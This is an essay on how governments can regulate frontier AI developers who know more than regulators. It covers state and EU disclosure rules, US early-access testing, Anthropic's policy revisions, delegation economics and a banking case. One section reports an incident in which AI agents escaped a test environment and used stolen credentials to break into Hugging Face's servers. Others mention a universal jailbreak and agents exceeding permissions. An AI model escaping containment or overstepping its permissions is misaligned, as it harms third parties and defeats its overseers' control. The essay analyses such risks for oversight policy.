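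California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more directly, requiring the largest developers to send officials confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both also require developers to review their assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Developers set their own criteria for when a change to a model requires a new disclosure. A company could retrain a model a little every day, treat each change as minor, and have a very different model by the end of the quarter.

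The summaries illustrate a gap that has little to do with expertise. Neither law requires companies to provide the underlying test data or methods, or gives officials an independent way to check a company's account. Even an expert evaluator could not verify a conclusion from a document that omits how the company reached it. Requiring the data would fix this, but the state would then need people who can interpret it.

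New York requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew their registration every two years. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's act, protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report concerns.

### Needing information to get information

Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem in the rules on internal use. A regulator normally establishes jurisdiction over an activity, then compels disclosure, then checks compliance. Jurisdiction over an internal model may depend on how much computing power was used to train it, what it can do and how staff use it. The regulator needs those facts to establish jurisdiction, but it cannot compel the company to disclose them until it has done so.

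Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from developers, which is more access than either state law provides. But officials would have to know whom to ask. The bill would ban developers from deploying a model without complying, but only when the model left their custody. A company could therefore run a very capable system internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part, and officials might never find out unless an employee told them or the company released it.

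Regulators can identify AI companies more easily than the models those companies have. Officials don't need a register to know that OpenAI exists, but they cannot learn whether a company has trained a model much stronger than its public ones and is using it to build the next. New York's register does not solve this problem because it lists developers, not their internal systems.

The problem comes from how legislators drafted the rules, and they could fix it by requiring developers to report every model above a certain size, released or not, so that the regulator knows what to ask about. Kwon and Casper discuss several possible triggers for reporting. A limit on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be fairly easy to verify but might not track danger well. A rule based on what the model does, such as work the company relies on, or on its access to sensitive systems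 would be better targeted but would depend on the company's own reports. A company that hid a model would still be hard to catch under any of these rules, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

### Learning about accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the European Union had learned of this from a company blog post. The European Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers at the time. It has since opened a channel for public complaints, another for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers.

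Signatories to the European Code must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release it. California and New York shorten their usual reporting deadlines to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties address Benifei's complaint, but Kwon and Casper note that incident reports cover only failures. An official who does not know how often a company's agents normally exceed their permissions will struggle to tell whether a reported incident was isolated or followed many near misses.

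### Early access in the United States

The US federal government has tried to obtain information through a formally voluntary arrangement. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore fall outside the framework. The order also rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence.

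Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which suspended public access until July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is now voluntary "in name only". In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the order as a de facto licensing regime.

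Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to hold back a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that the president can do this in secret and without clear legal limits. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

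Officials evidently learned enough about these models to want to delay them. Outsiders cannot judge whether officials understood what they had learned, because nobody has published the standards they applied. Conner (2026) also asks, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. If it does, Britain's AISI could lose the kind of early access that let it find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5.

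### OpenAI, METR and three dismissals

Access that depends on a company's goodwill also depends on the employees who deal with outsiders. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact and that both he and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

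OpenAI says an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not link them to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

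The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied any foul play in their dealings with METR and denied leaking to *The Information* concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

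The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot discuss without revealing more confidential material. But on either account, the company's policies determined what its staff could tell the organisation investigating it, and the company decided whether they had broken those policies. A law could give an evaluator a right to specified information and protect employees who supply it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the White House accord is nonbinding, so it gives its auditors no such legal backing.

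### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

Companies have real reasons to resist wider access. Their training methods and tests come from expensive research, and a competitor could save a lot of money by learning which approaches failed. Kwon and Casper accept that information given to a regulator might leak, be stolen by hackers or become public through transparency laws. A company might also record fewer problems if it knew every record would go to an official who could fine it.

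American nuclear inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results. Kwon and Casper cite such cases as evidence that officials can check a company's claims while keeping its secrets, though they acknowledge that doing so for AI would require secure facilities and expert staff. The American executive order already makes early access subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, so its drafters evidently thought a government could examine an unreleased model without revealing the developer's secrets.

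Dangerous findings are harder to share, because a thorough report on how to get a model to help with a biological weapon could be useful to someone who wants to build one. Each additional copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, and Kwon and Casper warn that foreign states may go after internal models in particular. Requiring security clearances reduces the risk by limiting who can read such material, but it also excludes outside scientists who might spot a mistake. Most AI company employees also lack clearances, so many may be unable to read classified rules that govern their work.

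Tiered access can limit that drawback. A regulator might publish its overall conclusion, give the test results to a wider group of reviewers, and share the working attack only with a few cleared specialists. Officials can examine the most sensitive material, such as the model's weights, on the developer's computers and under its security, without needing their own copy, provided that the company cannot choose which experiments they run.

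Regulators could learn more by placing staff inside the labs. The three former OpenAI researchers urged the company to keep its commitment to embed outside safety auditors. An embedded auditor can see tests that staff abandoned and ask about incidents that nobody thought worth reporting, without taking documents out of the building. She can also pick up some of the know-how that documents leave out, as visitors to the laser laboratories Collins studied did. To do so, she must already be skilled enough to ask good questions.

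## The pace of change

The argument's third premise is that outsiders can never catch up with developers' knowledge because it changes too fast. Even a regulator with staff inside the labs could write a requirement for one generation of models and see it take effect during the next. Anthropic is a useful test case because it publishes a dated log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models.

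### Release dates and rule dates

The table lists some of Anthropic's releases and the first nine versions of its policy alongside Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and a set of technical standards from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

| Period | Some Claude releases | Responsible Scaling Policy | European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude (March) | 1.0 (September) | Commission requests the standards (May) |
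| 2024 | Claude 3 (March) | 2.0 (October) | AI Act becomes law (August); work on the Code begins (September) |
| First half of 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May) | 2.1 (March), 2.2 (May) | First deadline for the standards passes (April) |
| Second half of 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 (September), Haiku 4.5 (October), Opus 4.5 (November) | No change | Final Code appears (July); duties begin (August) |
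| First half of 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (June) | 3.0 (February), 3.1 and 3.2 (April), 3.3 (May) | – |
| Second half of 2026 | Mythos 5.2 (November) | 3.4 (July) | Commission gains enforcement powers (August) |

The models changed fast. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Fable 5 twelve days later, which is less time than any government would need to draft a regulation, consult on it and pass it. Nolan (2026) reported that Fable 5 was the first widely released model from a class that the company had initially considered too dangerous for the public. Opus 5 came next, and according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* it was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

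But most requirements do not need to change with every model. California's deadline for reporting serious incidents was the same for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. A rule has to last about as long as the safeguards it describes, and Anthropic's revisions of its own policy are a better guide to how long that is. Between February and July 2026, the company issued a new version about every five weeks, but most of the changes were small. The policy has had two major revisions, the first 13 months after the original version and the second 16 months later.

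The European Code took just over nine months to draft. It was finished about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline, but still in less time than Anthropic left between major revisions of its policy. Enforcement took longer because European legislators had set it to start in August 2026. All eight revisions of Anthropic's policy came between the start of work on the Code and that date. The legislators could have chosen an earlier date without knowing more about the models.

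JTC 21 fits the premise better. The Commission wanted the committee's standards by April 2025, but they weren't ready. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted special measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. However, these standards cover high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, not frontier models. The delay probably has more to do with how long a large committee takes to agree than with how fast AI changes.

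Many of Anthropic's revisions also had little to do with new knowledge of its models. According to the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 3.2 let a group of trustees who help oversee the company request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must receive those reports in full. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic responded to competition by dropping its promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its rivals did. A regulator could keep up with changes like these without knowing how to train a model.

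### How a requirement ages

Anthropic's first policy included specific figures for testing, such as using 1% of compute (computing power) to draw out a model's abilities and leaving a sixfold buffer before a danger threshold. The company found that such details can go out of date when researchers develop new methods, so its October 2024 revision asks testers to match the effort it expects from potential attackers. If attackers start spending far more on drawing out dangerous abilities, a company following the new requirement would have to spend more too, while the old rule would let it stop at 1%.

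Anthropic also stopped setting its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand had become impractical. Staff now have to argue that a model is still well short of each threshold. The two prompt-injection tests that OpenAI retired had instead become too easy.

The type of safeguard can also change. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it added safeguards that send queries on some topics to the less capable Opus 4.8. A rule written a few months earlier might have required developers to train each model to refuse such queries, without allowing them to pass the queries to a weaker model. A requirement to prevent users from obtaining dangerous help would have covered both methods.

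The best-known specific requirement in AI law is a compute threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train it. Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that regulators liked this measure because, for several years, developers had reliably made models more capable by putting more data and compute into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Few companies could afford this, and officials could track the chips and energy they used.

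The threshold becomes less useful when developers find ways to improve their models other than adding training compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold, and then makes it much more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The model may now be more dangerous, but it is still below the threshold. Caputo wrote when companies were reportedly disappointed with the returns from pretraining, though he noted that experts disagreed about whether it was reaching a limit. The threshold has this weakness whether or not pretraining is reaching a limit. It can also cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, more models that are nowhere near the frontier will cross it.

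European legislators foresaw some of this. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities and must keep the criteria up to date. But Caputo expects officials with limited resources to rely on the number more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives them a clear cutoff.

A requirement stated as an outcome lasts longer, but it tells people less about what to do. An instruction to drive at a reasonable speed, for example, will never go out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) mentions that Montana had a speeding law like this from 1995 to 1998. The state's supreme court then struck it down because it was too vague.

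Broad wording can age too, as Dickinson's main example shows. In 1986 the US Congress passed a law against hackers that made it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to certain government computers. Ten years later, Congress extended the law to almost any computer connected to the internet. Once most office workers had such a computer, prosecutors could argue that an employee who broke an employer's computer policy, perhaps by checking personal email, had committed a federal crime. The Supreme Court did not rule out that reading until 2021, by six votes to three. The law had no technical specification that could become obsolete, but its effect changed as computer use spread.

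### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests how regulators could cope with fast change. Rule-based regulation requires or forbids specific behaviour, for example by telling developers to train models with human feedback. Principle-based regulation states an aim, such as that models should be safe and secure, and lets companies decide how to meet it. The paper treats these as two ends of a spectrum, with different requirements belonging at different points on it.

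Their advice for frontier AI depends on seven assumptions:

- **A.** The risks are poorly understood and change rapidly.
- **B.** Many safety practices are still new, so it is often unclear what companies should do.
- **C.** Developers are best placed to innovate on safety. They employ many of the leading researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models.
- **D.** Developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and the market will probably push them to invest too little in safety.
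- **E.** Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- **F.** Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.
- **G.** Frontier developers are large enough to cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schmidt could have accepted A, B, C and E in 2023. The researchers reach a different conclusion mainly because of assumption D. They want legislators to make principles binding, regulators and independent third parties to watch closely how developers apply them, and governments to build expertise urgently. Regulators could investigate companies and correct their practices, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practices emerge and regulators become more skilled, specific rules would gradually replace many of the principles.

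The researchers would favour more rules from the start if adequate safeguards already existed and officials could describe them, if others, such as universities, could innovate as well as developers, and if legal certainty were a priority. In 2024 they did not think these conditions held overall, but they thought officials could already write specific rules for some measures. Officials could probably do so for more measures now, as FAR.AI's minimal standard suggests.

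To decide who should fill in the details, Schuett and colleagues compare legislatures, regulators and standards bodies. They ask how much each one knows or could learn, how easily it can update a requirement, and whether its incentives fit the aim. They also ask whether a higher authority could supervise it or take the task back. They then apply their framework to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023:

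| Practice | How specific for now | Who should fill in the details |
|---|---|---|
| Policies linking capabilities to safeguards | Abstract | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract | Mainly developers |
| Reporting information to government and others | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including protection of weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
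| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for flaws in models | Regulators for software; standards bodies and companies for models |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards bodies, with help from companies |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Government bodies for priorities; researchers for methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract | Standards bodies for objectives; developers for techniques |
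| Controls on training data | Abstract | Mainly developers, with recommendations from standards bodies |

Even in 2024, researchers who accepted that developers knew much more than regulators still did not think that fast change ruled out specific requirements in every case. Officials can ask for test results in much the same way even if the tests change every few months.

The developers' case is strongest on evaluations. The researchers point out that the best way to draw out a model's abilities can vary a lot between models, and that a developer's own staff know what works on theirs. This is hard to reconcile with assumption F, because if only insiders can tell whether a test pushed the model hard enough, a regulator might unknowingly approve a weak test. The researchers say that regulators can consult independent experts and that judging a practice is significantly easier than specifying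 it, but they don't demonstrate the second claim. AISI's record of finding flaws gives that claim some support, and the institute took only six days to report on Anthropic's Mythos.

### Developers' knowledge goes stale too

Fast change also makes some of what developers know obsolete. In 2023 Anthropic decided it would need stronger safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later, it concluded that that level of ability did not call for them. It revised its threshold for the automation of AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and it admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

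A developer's staff still see each new model first, and they have had plenty of practice at working out how new models behave. Giving outsiders early access would remove much of the head start, since nobody has years of experience with a three-week-old model. The staff's practice is harder to match, but outside testers who examine every leading company's models may get a kind of practice that a single developer's staff do not.

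This makes it more realistic for a regulator to keep up, if it hires people who can test models. A regulator that only reviews companies' documents might never learn enough to write its own rules. Buhl and colleagues had a similar worry about safety cases. Schuett and colleagues advise governments to build expertise from the outset to prevent this, but a legislature could easily pass the principles without paying for the experts.

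What reviewers learn probably depends on how they work. Those who read one company's reports will learn how that company argues, while those who attack several companies' models will find out which safeguards hold. FAR.AI did the latter and was then able to write a standard. A legislature could also set dates by which the regulator must either turn each principle into a rule or explain publicly why it is too early to do so.

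### What slow rules preserve

Rules that are hard to change can lock in poor practice. In 2023, a regulator might reasonably have required developers to use human feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Schuett and colleagues note that by the following year, research suggested that acting directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. Under such a rule, companies would have had to keep using the older method and would have had less reason to develop the newer one. Detailed rules can also encourage companies to game them. The researchers cite Volkswagen, which designed diesel cars to pass emissions tests but pollute more on the road.

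Dickinson adds that American agencies struggle to update old rules. They have to produce analyses, answer public comments and prepare for lawsuits, so they often avoid making or revising rules. He also warns that early regulation can protect established companies and lock in early designs. He would mostly avoid new AI laws and let courts apply general principles, such as negligence, after someone has been harmed.

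This is a serious argument against detailed technical rules, but it does not support letting developers set their own standards, because under Dickinson's approach a judge would decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. That approach also works badly for the worst harms, because no court can undo a catastrophe and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

Legislators can lock in companies' early ideas as well as their own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that developers' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for the AI Act and for the laws in California and New York. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy into law in 2023, the 1% figure might still be law, but so might the company's promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

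A company that can revise its own standard quickly can also relax it quickly. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic gave the technical reason that the main threats it had in mind were more likely to involve jailbreaks or sabotage by AI systems than stolen weights. A regulator might well have accepted this reason, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to make the change.

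Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause in February 2026, though the promise had not become outdated in the way the 1% figure had. It now commits to delaying only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main rivals have strong safety measures. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. A rule that bound every frontier developer would avoid this problem, and Anthropic now thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough.

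## When the better-informed party should decide

Even if developers will always know more about their models than regulators do, they may use that knowledge to choose weaker safeguards than the public would want. Premise 4 leaves out this possibility because it bases who should decide only on who knows most. Since the late 1970s, economists have studied when the better-informed party should decide, usually using the example of an employer and a manager who knows more. In their models, the employer should hand over a decision if the manager's aims are close enough to her own, and the less the employer knows, the larger the difference in aims she should accept.

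Defenders of self-regulation tend to start with the industry's knowledge. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that an industry regulating itself lacks some of the knowledge it needs, but that a government would lack more. He accepts that self-interest also gets in the way. The economic models are useful because they measure ignorance and self-interest on the same scale.

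### Advice from an interested expert

A regulator could ask the developer for advice and then make the decision itself. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed advice from an expert whose aims differ somewhat from the listener's. The expert knows a number that matters to both, such as how strict a model's safeguards need to be, and the listener cannot check what the expert says. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert will in effect report only the range that the number falls in.

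Suppose a developer wants safeguards a little weaker than necessary, so it slightly understates the risk. The regulator expects this and adjusts the figure upward. The developer then has to report an even lower figure, and soon the regulator can't learn anything from exact figures. Broad grades can still be informative, because understating the risk by a whole grade would lead to weaker safeguards than the developer wants.

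The regulator could instead delegate, as aviation authorities do when they let aircraft makers' employees certify parts of a design. In the approach Bengt Holmström pioneered, the person in charge picks a set of permitted decisions and the expert chooses among them. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best set when the person in charge cannot use payments to influence the expert. If their aims are close enough, the person in charge should set limits and let the expert choose freely within them. The main worry about AI developers is that their safeguards will be too weak, so the relevant limit is a minimum standard.

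*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) offers the best support in economics for the developers' position. It shows that a decision-maker does better to delegate to a better-informed expert than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict is extreme. A regulator that approves or rejects safety cases has a veto, so this result seems to count against safety cases. But Dessein's decision-maker learns only what the expert proposes, whereas a regulator can test the evidence before ruling on it.

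### A worked example

Suppose the level of safeguards a model needs is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (the lightest) to 1 (the strictest). The developer knows the level needed but prefers a level lower by b. The public's loss is the square of the gap between the level chosen and the level needed, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. Apart from the direction of the bias, this is a standard textbook case, used in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024).

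A regulator that knows nothing about the model does best to choose 0.5, the middle of the scale. Its average loss is then the average squared distance from 0.5, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the regulator leaves the decision to the developer, the developer always sets safeguards b below the right level, so the loss is b². This is less than the 1/12 loss from the regulator guessing until b reaches about 0.29. So the public can be better off with a developer whose safeguards are always too weak by a quarter of the scale than with a regulator that is guessing.

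For advice, suppose the developer can report "low" or "high", with the boundary at c. The regulator responds with the middle of the reported band, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". A developer whose model needs exactly c must find the two responses equally good, or it would misreport cases near the boundary. It wants c − b, so c − b must lie halfway between the two responses, at c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 + 2b.

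With b at 0.1, the boundary is 0.7. The regulator sets 0.35 after a "low" report and 0.85 after a "high" one. A developer whose model needs 0.7 prefers 0.6, which is 0.25 from each of those levels.

Within a band of width w, the average loss is w²/12. The right level falls in that band with probability w, so the band adds w³/12 to the expected loss. The two bands here have widths 1/2 + 2b and 1/2 − 2b, so the expected loss is 1/48 + b².

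The same reasoning works for N grades. Each band has to be 4b narrower than the one below it, and the average width is 1/N. Write each width as 1/N plus a deviation. The deviations cancel when added together, and so do their cubes, while their squares add up to 4b²N(N² − 1)/3. Putting this into the sum of w³/12 gives an average loss of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The narrowest band must have a positive width, which requires 2N(N − 1)b to be less than 1. A bias of 0.1 or 0.2 therefore allows two grades. At 0.3 there is only one grade, so the advice is worthless and the regulator has to guess. Whenever the developer's advice is informative (N is at least 2), the second term alone is at least b², so relying on advice loses more than full delegation, in line with Dessein's result.

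Now suppose the regulator sets a floor, f, and the developer may choose any level at or above it. Whenever the level needed is under f + b, the developer would like to go below the floor, so it chooses f. The floor should therefore be the best single guess of the level needed in those cases, which is halfway between 0 and f + b. Solving f = (f + b)/2 gives f = b.

The floor then matters when the level needed is below 2b, which happens with probability 2b. The floor is in the middle of this band of width 2b, so the average loss there is (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Otherwise the loss is still b². The overall average loss is 2b × b²/3 + (1 − 2b) × b², or b² − 4b³/3.

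The table gives the average public loss under each arrangement.

| Developer's bias (b) | Regulator guesses | Regulator takes advice | Full delegation | Delegation above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The floor does best in every row, though it makes little difference at a bias of 0.1. To set the floor, the regulator needs a rough idea of the developer's bias but no knowledge of the particular model. Once the bias b reaches 0.5, the floor is also 0.5 and the developer never wants to go higher, so the regulator in effect decides alone.

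The figures for full delegation assume that the developer can go below 0, for example because 0 stands for some basic level of protection. If 0 means no safeguards, the developer cannot go lower, and the loss falls to b² − 2b³/3. At a bias of 0.3, the loss is 0.072, which is lower than with guessing but higher than with the floor.

Real regulators know something about the right level. Suppose a regulator can estimate it with a mean squared error of 0.02, which means it is typically off by about 0.14. The regulator does better than full delegation once b² exceeds 0.02, which is when the developer's bias, b, is larger than the regulator's typical error. It does better than the fixed floor once b exceeds about 0.16. Above that point the regulator should decide, even though the developer in this example knows the right level exactly. The regulator would do at least as well to use its estimate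 to set a separate floor for each model, since the developer could still choose stricter safeguards where it saw the need.

### Changing the assumptions

Weak safeguards may do much more damage than excessive ones. Suppose they are four times as bad for the same size of error. Full delegation then loses 4b², because the developer always errs on the weak side. A regulator that is guessing would raise its standard from 0.5 to 2/3 and lose 4/27, or about 0.148. Delegation therefore beats guessing only if b is below about 0.19, compared with 0.29 when both errors were equally bad. The best floor also doubles, from b to 2b.

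Someone who thinks overly strict safeguards are four times as bad, perhaps because they block useful medical research, would halve the floor instead. Choosing between these ratios is part of deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Developers are also unsure what their models need. If the developer's best estimate has a mean squared error of v, the loss from delegation is b² + v. When v is 0.01, the regulator in the example should decide once b exceeds 0.1. When v is 0.02 or more, the regulator does at least as well even if the developer has no bias.

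A developer can also decide how much to find out. Pei (2015), in *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, studied an adviser who must spend resources to get information before giving advice, and showed that such an adviser passes on everything it learns. But the adviser chooses what to learn. A developer might skip a test if it would not want to report the result, and it would then have nothing to disclose under a law requiring it to disclose results. The regulator would have to order the test or run it.

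Officials can be biased too. They may prefer safeguards that are too strict, because the public may blame them for an accident but not for a useful product that came out a year late. If they aim too high by 0.1, the regulator's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.03, and the developer's bias must exceed about 0.17, rather than 0.14, before the regulator should decide. Officials' bias is probably a better argument for developers than their superior knowledge, because a regulator can narrow the knowledge gap by hiring engineers, but that wouldn't remove its bias.

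Delegation also depends on the regulator keeping its promise to accept the developer's choice. If a developer with a bias of 0.1 chooses 0.5, the regulator can work out that the model needs 0.6 and will be tempted to raise the requirement. A developer that expects this will treat its choice as advice and start distorting it to influence the regulator. In *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), the person in charge deals with a long series of experts, which gives her a reason to keep her promises. If the experts' bias is small, the best rule she can sustain is to let them decide up to a threshold.

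Advice can work better than it does in the example if the developer cannot lie freely. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats Crawford and Sobel's assumption that experts can lie without penalty as one extreme. At the other extreme, experts can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, and most real cases fall between the two. Penalties for false statements and tests that outsiders can repeat both make AI developers less free to lie.

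An intermediary may also help. Dessein found that handing control to an intermediary is sometimes best, which gives some support to Ball's private bodies if their aims lie between the developer's and the public's. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* disputes Dessein's preference for delegation. In its model, a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior official with the opposite bias, and for some levels of disagreement this works better than delegating. An auditor known to be stricter than the regulator might play a similar role.

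### When the regulator learns only from the firm

So far, this section has treated the regulator's knowledge as fixed. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) models an agency that can learn about the industry only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. A legislature decides whether to give this agency power over the firm. The main result is that the more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm.

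He also finds that if the agency and the firm want different things, the firm invests less in regulating itself, because it fears the agency will take over its work and use it for the agency's own ends. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to invent a stronger filter if it expected the regulator to make the filter compulsory for every product, and the regulator could then have fewer good ideas to adopt.

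McCarty's model only partly fits AI. He assumes that the agency cannot run its own tests, but AISI and FAR.AI learned about safeguards by attacking AI models directly. His assumption is more accurate for models used only inside the company.

*Allocating lawmaking powers* (Grajzl and Murrell, 2007) emphasises that whoever regulates also fills the gaps in the rules. AI changes so fast that many cases will be ones nobody foresaw, so a developer that writes its own standard gains more discretion than the text suggests.

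### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking offers a real-world test of what firms do with superior knowledge. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. In 2007 Germany introduced international rules known as Basel II, which let a bank use its own models to work out how much capital it needed. The argument, much like the developers', was that banks knew their borrowers and the old rules were crude. Those rules generally treated all unsecured loans to companies as equally risky. Under the new approach, the bank estimated each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a lower estimate meant it needed less capital.

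The arrangement for banks was closer to a safety case than to full delegation. A supervisor had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. After approval, the bank had to check the model against actual defaults every year.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) made use of how German banks switched to the new rules. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data switched, and they moved their loans over one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, each of these banks had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. It estimated default risk for both, but a low estimate reduced the capital it had to hold only under the new rules. Many companies also borrowed from two of these banks at once, with one loan under each set of rules. A company's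 chance of default should be the same whichever bank estimates it.

The estimates were not the same. For the same company in the same year, banks reported a default risk 22% to 29% lower when the figure affected their capital. For a typical loan, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The averages for 2008 to 2012, across almost 300,000 yearly loan records, show the pattern:

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
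|---|---|---|
| Default rate the banks predicted | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were understating the risk. They charged higher rates on the loans they had reported as safer, even among loans to the same company in the same year. Supervisors did not see those rates. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

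The banks' expertise showed in the models that supervisors had approved, which were better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. But those models' estimates of default risk were too low overall, and they were furthest off where banks had most to gain. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower risks for the same company than better-funded banks did. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital, about nine times as many borrowers defaulted as the banks had predicted.

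Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. The problem was mainly in new loans. Banks did not lower their risk estimates for existing loans when the rules changed, and supervisors might have noticed if they had. Some of the problem could be innocent, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a borrower will tend to win that borrower's business. The researchers also considered whether rigid rules had stopped banks from correcting their models, but found that the mismatch between capital requirements and losses was greater where banks had more discretion.

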